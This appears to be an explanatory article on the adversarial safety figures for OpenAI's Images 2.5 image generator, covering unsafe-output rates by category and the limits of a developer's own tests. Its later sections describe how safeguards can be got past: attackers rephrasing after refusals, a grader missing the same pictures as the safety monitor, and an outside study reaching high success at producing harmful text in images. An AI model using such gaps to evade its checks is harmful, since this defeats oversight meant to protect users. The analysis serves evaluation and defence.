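OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen with Sunburst, and 1.41% with Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.64%.

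These rates suggest an improvement, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category. It compared the systems prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two systems gave different results. There were few such prompts because there were so few unsafe pictures.

The results by category for Sunburst show where the protection comes from:

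| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

For violence, the system usually answered a harmful prompt with an acceptable picture. For sexual content, it did so only about one time in ten and blocked nearly all the rest. The system therefore depends most on its checks when a prompt seeks nudity, the main concern in the tests of JPA, and the checks performed very well on these prompts. "Wrongdoing" has the highest unsafe rate, perhaps because a picture that helps someone commit a crime can look harmless.

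The small rates rest on very few pictures. OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts, but the sexual-content figures imply at least 193. If there were exactly 193, Sunburst showed one unsafe picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four.

OpenAI has already replaced this version with Images 2.6, which was released on 4 November 2026 according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, and the rates above shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

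### What a developer's own test can't show

OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy, built the safeguards and ran the grader. This limits what one can conclude from the results, but it doesn't make them wrong, and few outsiders could test each layer separately.

A fixed set of prompts measures resistance only to those prompts, a limit OpenAI acknowledges. A determined attacker will change a request after each refusal. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can suspend accounts, but a rate per prompt can still understate a persistent attacker's chance of success. The 1.09% rate also does not measure the share of all ChatGPT pictures that are unsafe, because almost nobody's requests resemble these prompts.

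OpenAI's grader is another source of doubt because it may miss the same harmful pictures as the safety monitor. Any such picture would pass the monitor and then be counted as safe. *UnsafeBench* found this kind of agreement between two classifiers from different developers. OpenAI mentions that its automatic labels may contain errors, but it doesn't report a comparison of the grader with human judges in either the 2.0 or the 2.5 card.

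Readers also can't easily follow progress from one card to the next. In the Images 2.0 card, 0.87% of the pictures in ordinary mode were unsafe and got past both checks. In the Images 2.5 card, the rate for the same model is 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which is larger than the gap between Images 2.0 and 2.5. It probably used different prompts or different grading, so only comparisons within one card are reliable.

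The 2025 addendum reported the share of allowed requests that the system refused, but the two newer cards also leave this out. A system that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so without this figure readers can't tell whether a lower unsafe rate means the system got better at distinguishing unsafe requests from allowed ones or refused more of both.

A test also covers only the harms its designers thought to include. *TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 90% in most settings at getting four commercial models, including GPT-Image-2, to produce pictures containing harmful text. Harmful text is a different harm from the nudity and violence in the tests of JPA, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's low rates for those categories.

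Outside testers can run the same prompts on several companies' systems and score the results with the same judge. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) did this for seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, and found that safety varied sharply between models and types of test. But outsiders usually can't tell which layer stopped a request, and a company can change its safeguards between tests. It would be better if developers gave independent testers access to the separate layers, let them adapt their attacks, and reported wrongful refusals on the same version of the system.
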